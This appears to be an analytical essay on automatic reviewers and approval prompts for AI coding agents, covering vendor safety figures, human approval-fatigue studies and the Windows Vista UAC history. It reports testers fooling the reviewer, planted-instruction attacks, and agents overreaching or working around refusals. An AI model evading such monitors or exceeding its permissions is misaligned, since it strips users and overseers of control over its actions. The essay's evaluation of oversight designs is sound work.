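OpenAI's reviewer approved 99% of the requests that users had themselves approved. This shows that it rarely blocks what users want, but not that it is safe, because a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%. The safety evidence comes from separate tests on mostly synthetic cases, in which the reviewer refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of the main kinds of attack using planted instructions. OpenAI's miss rate of about 10% on overreaching actions can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 17%, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones, and neither company has published results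 for the other's set.

OpenAI's testers found cases where they could mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer also never checks what the agent does inside the sandbox, so an agent can ruin files in the project folder without asking for approval. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer shouldn't count as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

Codex ends the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. According to OpenAI, a user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer also checks the retry, and can still refuse it if company policy forbids the action.

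### Automatic review becomes the default

At launch, auto mode was a research trial that users on team plans had to switch on. An administrator had to allow it first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Less than five months later, on 14 August 2026, it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's consumer and team plans. Hall (2026) confirmed the change that day in 9to5Mac's *PSA*.

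Anthropic left existing preferences in place, although it asked some users who had chosen a different default once whether they wanted to switch. It also stopped charging these customers for the reviewer's computing, which had made the safer alternative to bypass mode slightly more expensive to run.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. This extended automatic review beyond coding, to people who may not have version control to undo a mistake. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, including the enterprise plans that had been given extra time, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an independent guide. The exceptions were organisations using Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law and runs started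 by scripts. In scripted runs, Claude Code refuses any action that would need approval unless somebody has allowed it in advance.

Users can still return to manual approval with a keypress, but the product now steers those who do back to auto mode. According to Anthropic, when manual mode asks the user to approve a shell command, the prompt can include an option to approve it and switch to auto mode. When the agent presents a plan, the first choice is normally to accept it and continue in auto mode.

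OpenAI has moved more cautiously. According to its documentation, approval requests go to the user by default. In August, OpenAI added an `--approve-for-me` flag that hands them to Auto-review for a session (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*). The flag made Auto-review easier to turn on, but users still had to opt in. Inside OpenAI, Auto-review already accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app in April, measured by the amount of text processed.

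That spring, most of the products that Wang and colleagues surveyed still used approval prompts. Anthropic's change matters partly because it gives those vendors a large competitor whose product interrupts users much less.

### The productivity claims

Anthropic's commercial case rests mainly on two figures. Adopters complete 25% more pull requests, and Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

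The 25% figure doesn't show that auto mode caused the increase. Auto mode was still optional for most customers when Anthropic published the figure, so the adopters had chosen to use it. They may already have been the heaviest users, or may have joined teams that were reorganising their work around agents. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure the size or quality of the changes. Anthropic could have tested whether auto mode caused the increase by giving it first to a random half of the customers willing to use it.

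The ninefold figure is about what would be expected from removing most of the prompts. It measures how much less often the agent stops, not how much useful work it does between stops. It also isn't comparable to OpenAI's figure of 200, because OpenAI counted only stops for approval among its own staff, while Anthropic measured the time between interruptions across all Claude Code usage.

The customers' stories are a better argument for removing prompts than either average. An engineer at Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m., let it run until 5 a.m. and had three pull requests in the morning. An agent that stopped for approval a few minutes in couldn't have done that. For this kind of work, removing prompts lets users do something new, which is a stronger reason to buy than saving a few minutes of clicking.

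Another customer claim is less convincing. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May had included at least one block, which Vorwerck takes as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But if each session had 26 harmless actions, a reviewer that mistakenly blocked 0.4% of them would also interfere in about 10% of sessions, so Gusto's blocks could be largely false alarms. One Gusto engineer said the blocks he had encountered made sense, but the percentage doesn't show how typical his experience was.

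The same customers were happy to lose most of the prompts, but they didn't want the reviewer deciding everything and put some friction back. Garner Health's platform engineering manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, because he didn't want the agent acting for him in a conversation. Engineers at Nuro banned the most dangerous commands outright.

### Safety as a selling point

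Anthropic also advertised auto mode as safer than a rival product. It paid the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each against several agents. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its three newest models in auto mode, compared with 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review and 19.03% with Codex's protections off. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* repeated these figures for security professionals, who are buyers likely to care about the comparison.

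This comparison gives a buyer more information about the underlying models than about the reviewers. Even in bypass mode, which has no reviewer, attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. In Codex, where the starting rate was much higher, Auto-review was associated with a fall from 19.03% to 5.83%.

Another reason for caution is that Anthropic commissioned the test and chose to publish it. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, and the test left out the safeguards that both companies build into their browser extensions. Repeating a scenario ten times also gives less information than trying ten different ones. However, Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand, and Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, which if anything should have made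 them harder for Claude to resist.

A second outside test did more to help improve the product. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some of the ones that got through. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, Apollo tested it again with attacks it had withheld. The reviewer caught about half of the ones it had missed before, but let through about 2% of those it had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though Anthropic had already seen some of the attacks in one set.

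Under the lemons model, safety should lose out when buyers can't see it, and here a vendor was trying to make it visible. Anderson's worry about vendors paying for their own evaluations applies to both tests. Still, a company that publishes a rival's failure rate gives the rival a reason to publish a better one, and buyers can benefit from this even if each company picks tests that favor its own product.

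The companies are competing on how often their models and reviewers fail. A product can do very well on that measure without requiring its user's attention. So competition on safety has so far favoured safeguards that work while the user is doing something else.

### What is left of the friction

Auto mode still asks the user after repeated blocks, when the user's own rules require it, and before certain commands that would delete the whole disk or the user's home folder. In the terminal, the deletion prompt has a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, perhaps because the user is asleep, Claude Code refuses the command and the agent continues with other work.

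Auto mode also has something close to a typed confirmation. A user can lift many blocks by telling the agent that the action is allowed, but according to Anthropic the message has to name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" isn't enough to let the agent overwrite a branch's history, because the user has to name the branch. Each approval normally covers one action. Some attempts to send private data outside stay blocked even if the user approves them in the conversation, according to Anthropic's documentation.

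Auto mode is only partly selective friction. Selective friction depends on the action itself, whereas auto mode mostly asks because the reviewer has objected. If the reviewer wrongly decides that the user has already agreed to a deletion, the deletion goes ahead without a question. Misses in Anthropic's own test were typically of this kind. A team that always wants to confirm deletions from its production database therefore has to write that rule itself, and the engineers who made such adjustments in Vorwerck's stories were already comfortable with the settings.

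Auto mode also discourages the agent from stopping to clarify what the user meant, unless the user's instructions call for such questions. Most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed wanted those pauses. An agent that guesses wrong may waste an afternoon without doing anything the reviewer would recognise as dangerous.

Some evidence suggests that asking affects how often agents overreach. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, a Romanian news report, describes a study of about 7,500 runs. Removing one sentence about getting the user's consent raised Claude Code's rate of overreaching from 0% to 17.1%. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI overreached in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, an agent that asks before continuing. The products differ in other ways too, and changing the model inside a single product shifted the rate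 by up to 15.9 percentage points. Removing the sentence is therefore a cleaner test than the comparison with OpenHands, which is only suggestive.

Anthropic's next product extended automatic approval to code review. Claude Ship launched on 23 November 2026, according to *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* (Spargo, 2026). It can review a pull request, fix problems in it and approve it if the team's policy allows. One defence of auto mode is that a person will read the finished code even if nobody approved the commands that produced it. Claude Ship weakens that defence because perhaps nobody will read the routine changes it approves.

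Claude Ship keeps people involved where a mistake would be worse. In Anthropic's internal version, a change to written instructions may need no human reviewer once automated checks pass, an ordinary product change may need one, and a change in the riskiest group may need two. This is closer to selective friction than auto mode is, because the amount of human review depends on the kind of change rather than on whether a model objects.

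ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports Anthropic's results for its Claude Code team. Between June and September, merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share later reversed fell by more than 40%. With an exact doubling and a fall of exactly 40%, the team would still have reversed 20% more changes in total. Recent changes have also had less time to go wrong. Anthropic warns that the service can miss bugs and security flaws, and advises most customers to let it report its decisions for a while before they rely on them.

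Some users want to remove even the last few prompts. The prompt before deleting a home folder also appears in bypass mode, but by November 2026 Anthropic had added a setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`, that removes it there. Anthropic recommends the setting only for isolated environments whose contents the user can do without. On a disposable test machine, the prompt would protect nothing of value.

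## Does making users pay attention prevent harm?

Anthropic defended its switch to automatic review partly with an experiment on how well people answer approval prompts. In each of 1,053 coding sessions with paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of them (89%).

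If ordinary users do no better, routine approval prompts prevent very little harm. This doesn't show whether designs meant to counter complacency work, because the dangerous prompt had the same format as the harmless ones before it. Other researchers have given people better information or made them think before answering, with mixed results.

### What a person adds to the reviewer

Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The remaining counts can be calculated from these figures and the totals.

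| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The reviewer missed 116 commands, and people caught 6 of those, or about 5%. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only 6 more than the reviewer stopped alone.

If testers had caught the commands the reviewer missed at the same rate as the others, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. So the commands that got past the reviewer seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it planted, and a few confusing ones could account for much of the difference.

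Suppose that a person makes a second check and that one request in a thousand is as dangerous as the planted commands. At the testers' rate, people would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to catch one dangerous command that the reviewer had let through. A developer who answers a hundred prompts a day would need about eight years to answer that many.

But the experiment probably leaves out a user's main advantage over the reviewer, which is knowing what they asked for. The vendor inserted the dangerous command from outside, so knowing what they had asked for would have helped the testers less.

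### How much of the problem is fatigue

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate did not change. By the end, testers refused dangerous commands only slightly more often than Claude Code users refuse prompts in general (3%).

This fits approval fatigue, although Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. Someone who has already answered 50 prompts may simply be a person who clicks quickly.

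Fatigue within a session can't be the main problem, though, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even near the start. Judging by these figures, a product that showed the same prompts less often would raise detection to about 17%. It might do better if the testers had already formed their clicking habits over months of using agents, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

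Some evidence suggests that users' attention declines over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines people who review pull requests written by coding agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% came to approve more and 35% less. The paper attributes the overall rise more to habituation than to well-founded trust, because of how reviewers' effort on comments changed. But better code would also need fewer comments, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

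The 13.6% figure is also a poor guide to how people treat their own work. The testers were in an environment set up for the study, so they had nothing to lose by approving a destructive command. But knowing that someone was evaluating them might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also testing a feature it wanted to make the default. It doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, and someone who refused 13.6% of prompts at random would get the same score.

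### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic's other comparison used real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to sharing data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. "Serious" here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Anthropic says the gap held at every level of severity.

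This is the only evidence in this section about harm in people's own projects, but the selection of sessions makes it weak. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. Suppose the systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, and ten in each mode went seriously wrong. The rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the amount of harm was the same. Anthropic doesn't publish the counts needed to rule this out.

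Users also chose their own mode, and those who follow Anthropic's advice to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems will use manual approval for the work where mistakes are most serious. The grading could also favour auto mode, because a model that too readily classifies actions as requested by the user would pass the same actions that the automatic reviewer wrongly allows.

### A study in which people refused more

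People did much better in an experiment on everyday tasks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports results from 113 Americans who don't work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

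Yan compared three ways of handling permission. The first group approved or refused every action. In the second, a model let some actions run and referred the others to the user. The third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Asked about every action | Model referred some actions | Users wrote rules |
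|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts that were overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People made the final decision about overreach in both of the first two groups, so this isn't a case of human approval matching automated review. The model blocked nothing. It allowed eight actions and referred ten to people, including all seven that were overreach. If it had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven necessary actions. So Yan's results don't conflict with Anthropic's finding that a model can spot bad actions more reliably than people do.

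The model's group is a better test of selective friction because it got the same seven questions with fewer harmless ones around them. This group blocked slightly less overreach than the people who had to answer everything. The difference is small enough to be chance, but nothing suggests that fewer prompts made anyone more alert. An 18-action session may also have been too short to tire people.

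The group that wrote rules did worst, mainly because people avoided committing themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked about an overreach action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. That approval rate may be high partly because people who strongly objected to an action had already chosen "never" and so weren't asked. But even counting everything that "never" blocked automatically, the group stopped only 40% of the overreach. Having written rules might also have made people feel safe and therefore less careful, an effect called risk compensation, but the group didn't report feeling reliably more in control than the others.

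Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that answered every prompt, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many travellers would welcome it. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the overreach. Only 21% approved the public post about travelling.

### Whether people look harder when danger is common

Dangerous requests were far more common in Yan's study than in Anthropic's, which might be why Yan's participants caught a larger share of them. Research on visual search has repeatedly found that people miss a target more often when it rarely appears. They stop looking sooner and become more willing to conclude that nothing is there. This is a known worry in baggage screening and mammography, where nearly every image shows nothing dangerous.

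The rare-target effect could explain some of the difference between the two studies, because Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous prompt in a whole session, while Yan's participants saw several within about ten minutes. But the results within Yan's study don't follow that pattern. Overreach made up 39% of the prompts for people who answered everything and 70% for those who got the model's referrals, but the second group didn't refuse a larger share of it. For people who wrote rules, the figure was 52%, and they refused the smallest share of the overreach they were asked about.

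The effect may level off once danger is this common, and going from one dangerous prompt in fifty to one in three could matter a great deal. Yan's study can't test that, but it does suggest that something else contributed to the gap between the two experiments. The wording of the prompts is a good candidate. Yan described every action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved, whereas a developer typically has to work out what a command does.

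### Showing people the consequence

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* directly tests the effect of better information. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so even a user who reads the request carefully could approve it.

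The researchers had 80 unpaid volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They gave 20 people each of four interfaces:

| | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
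| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last interface showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give the auditor those rows. It displayed this next to the user's original instruction and let the user decide.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The difference between the log and the stated consequence could be due to chance, and neither interface worked well when the problem ran through several intermediate steps. The researchers also didn't preregister their analysis. Still, the drop from 55% to 24% is large, and it suggests that many of the errors with ordinary prompts happen because people can't tell what they are approving, a problem that closer attention wouldn't fix.

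People took twice as long to answer the better prompts and refused a few more safe requests. That is worthwhile when half of all requests are unsafe, but less so as unsafe requests become rarer. If one request in a hundred were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment, the best interface would stop about 31 more unsafe requests out of every 10,000 requests than the short description would. People would also refuse almost 580 more safe requests, or about 19 for each additional unsafe one stopped. This is a reason to reserve such prompts for the few actions where a mistake would do serious harm.

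Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, which may also be partly because plans give them more information. Wang and colleagues point out that plans are among the most informative things an agent shows for approval, while most permission prompts are a raw command on a single line. Users who read a plan can compare it with what they wanted.

People do notice when something has visibly gone wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the programmers who often missed silent defects readily identified faulty work when a check failed in front of them. One person interviewed for the paper said an AI's reference to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Stopping to warn users of a specific danger might have a similar effect, but an agent can do this only if its software has detected the danger.

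### Making people think first

Some designs try to make the user reason before answering. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions, and medicine has used them for years, as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on people taking advice from an AI.

The study's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained why, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to click to see it, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

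When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64% of the time in choosing which ingredient to remove. The three forcing designs reduced this to 48% and raised the share of correct choices from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI got 49% right on the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. No design was clearly better than the others.

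Forcing also didn't make people more accurate overall. They chose the right ingredient 57% of the time, compared with 56% for those who saw the advice immediately. With the AI wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing reduced accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. The researchers didn't report a test of that difference, but it suggests that people who question bad advice may also reject some good advice.

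The evidence is fairly weak for the experiment's best-known finding, that people liked the designs least where they worked best, which would make them harder to sell. On a five-point scale, people's wish to use the system frequently averaged 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust didn't differ significantly either, although people found the forcing designs more complex.

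The evidence for the claimed trade-off is correlational. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust it less and like it less, but catching an AI's mistakes is a good reason to trust it less, whatever the interface. We also can't tell from 15 minutes of choosing ingredients how annoying a 30-second wait would be after six months.

Later results have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment (n = 373) in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into people's judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had also found smaller benefits for such people on one of their measures.

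### Asking for a reason before approval

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose that agents pause at high-stakes moments and show users a question, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?", before they can approve. They also suggest that users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and that the agent offer alternatives to choose from instead of a single action to accept or refuse.

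Mitchell and colleagues don't test the idea in their position paper, but they do answer some objections to it. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. Another objection is that better explanations and logs would be enough. They reply that users rarely study explanations in depth, and that explanations can increase trust in wrong answers. The results on stated consequences suggest that this second reply is too pessimistic, at least for explanations that are short and easy to check.

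The closest test of their question is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), in which 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a final judgment, one group identified an assumption behind a step in the plan, another said what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a control group just pressed "Proceed".

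People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often. The difference was significant compared with the "what if" group, but not compared with people who got no question. The abstract's claim that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is true as a ranking, but the results don't show that asking it was better than asking nothing.

A further analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks makes the result harder to interpret. The ranking reverses, with the assumptions group giving the least accurate feedback and the "what if" group the most accurate. Tasks containing errors also go from being harder than the others to being easier. Swapping right and wrong answers in the analysis would produce both reversals. If that happened, the adjusted result would favour the assumptions question even over no question. Otherwise, the assumptions question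 made people less accurate.

Users also misjudged which question helped. They rated "what if" as more helpful, even though the users who were asked it accepted faulty work most often. If buyers choose between agents by how useful the friction feels, they could pick the ones that do less to stop them from accepting faulty work.

People could also learn to get past a request for reasons. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a forcing function may improve the average result of an experiment while teaching experienced reviewers to type meaningless text. It adds that if an impossible deadline stays in place, reviewers have even less time to think about the most important cases. Neither Buçinca's experiment nor Ghosh's lasted long enough to test whether people learn to get past such requests. In both, people were also judging advice or drafts, and no irreversible action was about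 to follow.

### Planting fake dangers

A product could test whether its users are paying attention. Airports test baggage screeners with software that adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures and records whether the screeners report them. Mitchell and colleagues propose the same for agents, with tests they call "canaries". If a reviewer misses tests, an employer could give them a break, move them to other work or retrain them.

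This should work well as a measurement. Ten tests are usually enough to distinguish a person who catches 15% of dangerous requests from one who catches 60%, because the first will catch one or two and the second about six.

Planted tests are less certain to make people more careful. They would make dangerous-looking requests more common, which should help if the rare-target effect applies to approval prompts. Yan's results give only limited reason to doubt this, since overreach was common in every group. Users might also come to assume that any alarming prompt is a test. This would be harmless if they still refused it, but if failing a test had no consequences, they might stop caring and approve it.

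Attaching consequences to how well reviewers catch fakes also creates problems. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge someone's performance. They also warn about Goodhart's law, by which a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it. For example, a developer whose bonus depended on catching fakes might learn what the fakes look like.

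### What selective friction would still have to overcome

Selective friction gives users fewer prompts, but dangerous ones are still rare. In the earlier invented example, with three stops a day and a 5% yearly chance of a serious accident, one stop in 13,200 would be dangerous. With a hundred prompts a day, it would be one in 440,000. Even with three stops a day, the user would still learn that the answer is nearly always yes, because people usually do mean to delete what they tell an agent to delete.

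The stops in that example have to catch at least 44% of accidents to be worth their $440 a year. If they caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, they would save only $136. If they caught 76%, the share of unsafe requests that people refused when they saw the consequence, they would save about $760. But half the requests in that study were unsafe, and nobody knows how much of the advantage would remain if only one in 13,200 were.

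The evidence on limiting the number of prompts is mostly theoretical. In the fatigue model of *Oversight Has a Capacity*, safety is highest when the system sends only some actions to the reviewer. The paper also shows that choosing which actions to send would be hard. Reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions by risk agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An agent that stops only for "risky" actions will therefore stop too often for some users and too rarely for others.

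Refusing an action doesn't always prevent the harm either. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way to do something after a refusal, and that practitioners had seen agents do more than they were asked without breaking any permission rule. A well-designed pause before an agent deletes a database won't help if the agent can empty the same tables with a script the user has already approved.

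Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes personally is sensible when only the user knows what they intended. But its experiment measured how people respond to a dangerous command hidden among routine ones, which is a different task from reviewing an action they already know is important. The other experiments described here were short and used simulated actions or writing exercises. None followed people for months in their own work, with rare interruptions and real consequences for mistakes.

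## Can default settings and company policy keep friction in place?

A vendor can make its agent stop for the user's attention by default and let users turn this off. An employer can lock the setting so that its staff can't change it. Companies have used both methods to keep unpopular friction in place. But in the best-documented case, a security prompt in Windows Vista, much of the benefit didn't depend on users paying attention.

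### Why defaults persist, and when they don't

People often keep a product's default settings. Changing them takes effort, many users never learn that they can, and some take the defaults as advice. Madrian and Shea, in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically. Far more new employees took part than before, and many kept the contribution rate and fund that the company had picked.

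An employee can forget about a retirement plan for years, but an approval prompt reminds the user of the default every time it appears, and it may include an option to turn it off, such as "don't ask again".

A user who dislikes a default can weigh the one-off effort of changing it against the daily burden of keeping it. Suppose it takes five minutes to find and change a setting. In the invented example from earlier, a hundred prompts took ten minutes a day, so the user would recover those five minutes in half a day. Three stops took two minutes a day, so recovering them would take two and a half days. This calculation ignores the value of the protection and the inertia that keeps people on a default long after changing it would save them time. Still, a default should preserve occasional friction much better than frequent friction.

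### The prompts in Windows Vista

Before Vista reached consumers in 2007, most people used Windows with administrator rights, which let any program they started change any part of the system. Software makers came to rely on this, often unintentionally. Russinovich writes in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* that even viewing the time zone in Windows XP's clock settings required administrator rights.

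Vista's User Account Control ran programs with limited rights even when an administrator started them. If a program needed more rights, for example to install software or turn off the firewall, the screen dimmed and the user had to approve a prompt. Someone with a limited account had to enter an administrator's password. Ordinary programs couldn't draw over the dimmed screen or click on it, so malware couldn't easily fake the prompt or answer it.

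*User Account Control*, a Microsoft blog post by Ben Fathi from the development of Windows 7, presents data the company collected from customers who had agreed to share it.

| | Early Vista | By August 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Different programs and tasks causing prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 |
| Prompts approved by home users with administrator accounts | 89% | 91% |
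| Windows' own components among the 50 most frequent causes | 17 | 29 |

A session ran from logging on to logging off, or for 24 hours at most. People approved about nine prompts in ten, and they didn't become more selective as prompts became rarer. A larger share of the remaining prompts may have been legitimate, so this doesn't prove carelessness. A laboratory study gives better evidence of it, since only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. Fathi wrote that Microsoft was concerned people were responding out of habit.

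Most people nevertheless left the feature on. CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008) reports internal Microsoft research in which 88% of Vista users had it running. Some of them probably didn't know how to turn it off, and Fathi admitted that the setting was hard to find. But the prompts were also rare compared with those of coding agents. If a third of daily sessions brought one five-second prompt, the average user spent less than two seconds a day on them. A user who spent five minutes looking for the off switch would then have needed six months to save that much time.

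Claude Code users can face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, and they start a quarter of their sessions in bypass mode. They are also developers, who are used to changing settings, so the number of prompts explains only part of the difference.

Although the prompts took little time on average, people hated them. One user complained to Microsoft about having to confirm things they had just told the computer to do. Schneier objected in *Microsoft Vista's Endless Security Warnings* that users stop reading such dialogs and click through them from muscle memory. Apple ran a television commercial in which a security guard kept interrupting the character representing a Windows PC to ask him to "cancel or allow". In January 2009, a Microsoft reseller wrote in a comment on a company blog post that a customer wanted to switch to Apple because of the prompts.

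The average also doesn't show when the prompts appeared. People install most of their software when a computer is new, so they saw the most prompts just as they were forming an opinion of Vista. An agent that asks for many permissions in its first week has the same problem, even if it rarely interrupts users later.

### Annoying users in order to change software

David Cross, a Microsoft manager who had worked on UAC, told a security conference in 2008, "The reason we put UAC into the platform was to annoy users." He added that he was serious. According to CRN, Microsoft wanted people to stop using administrator accounts and software makers to stop writing programs that needed them. A program that set off a prompt every time it started would irritate its customers, which would give its maker a reason to rewrite it.

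This part of the plan seems to have worked, since the number of programs and tasks causing prompts fell by 78%. Some of that fall may be because people install less software as a computer ages, which Fathi gives as one reason for the drop in sessions with prompts. Microsoft was also defending a feature that its customers disliked. But such a large drop is hard to explain unless many software makers changed their programs. The improved programs also helped people who approved every prompt without reading it.

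The prompts were less effective as a direct defence against malware. Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, wrote that Microsoft had dropped an early goal of making them a reliable barrier. Malware already running on a computer could hijack a legitimate approval or set off a prompt that would fool even a careful user. It could also steal or delete the user's files without administrator rights. Much of the malware of the time stopped working under Vista because its authors had also assumed it would have those rights, but they could adapt.

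The reform made users click through prompts and hurt Microsoft's reputation. Vista had other problems too, so it is hard to say how many sales Microsoft lost because of the prompts.

Windows 7 reduced the friction. According to Microsoft's *What's New in User Account Control*, Vista had offered only "on" and "off", while Windows 7 offered four levels and included a link to the setting in the prompt. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, a post from early 2009, announced a looser default, under which Windows prompts users when other companies' programs try to change the system but not when users change Windows' own settings. Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims* reports the company's estimate of the effect.

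Microsoft decided which prompts to drop partly by asking whether developers could exploit the exemption. Windows itself had caused about 40% of Vista's prompts, and these did nothing to make other companies fix their software. Microsoft therefore removed the prompts from many of Windows' own tools. It kept the prompt for the command window, because developers could have used an exempt command window to get administrator rights for their own scripts.

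Users had also asked for a list of trusted programs that would never prompt. Microsoft refused because it expected developers to add their own programs to the list during installation instead of fixing them. This was a kind of selective friction, but Microsoft chose which programs would prompt partly by whose behaviour a prompt might change, whereas selective friction for agents usually depends on how much damage an action could do.

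Under the looser default, malware could misuse the exempt Windows tools to gain administrator rights without a prompt. Russinovich acknowledged this but argued that users were no worse off, since malware could get past the prompts anyway. Microsoft also rewrote the prompts that remained. In its tests of the new designs, 83% of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a prompt.

Agent vendors have mostly given users the exemptions that Microsoft refused. A "don't ask again" button spares the user repeated prompts, but it also removes any pressure to fix the cause. The fix might be a test suite that runs without network access, or a sandbox that covers more of a project's ordinary work. OpenAI similarly recommends that users of Auto-review adjust the sandbox's limits with narrow additions if too many mundane actions need review, instead of leaving the reviewer to keep approving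 the same requests.

But annoyed users may not put pressure on the right company. A Vista prompt named a program, so customers could complain to the program's maker. A coding agent's prompt usually concerns a command the agent chose, so users will probably blame the agent's vendor, whose easiest response is to remove the prompt.

### A delay imposed by a platform owner

Microsoft relaxed its prompts while Apple was using them as a selling point for its own computers. Google is now adding much heavier friction to Android, whose users have fewer alternatives.

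Google is starting to require developers of Android apps to verify their identity and register their apps. People who want an app from an unverified developer will have to complete what Google calls the advanced flow. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, describes the steps:

1. The user turns on developer mode and confirms that nobody is coaching them.
2. They restart the phone and unlock it again.
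3. After a one-day wait, they confirm the change with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
4. They can then allow apps from unverified developers for seven days or indefinitely.

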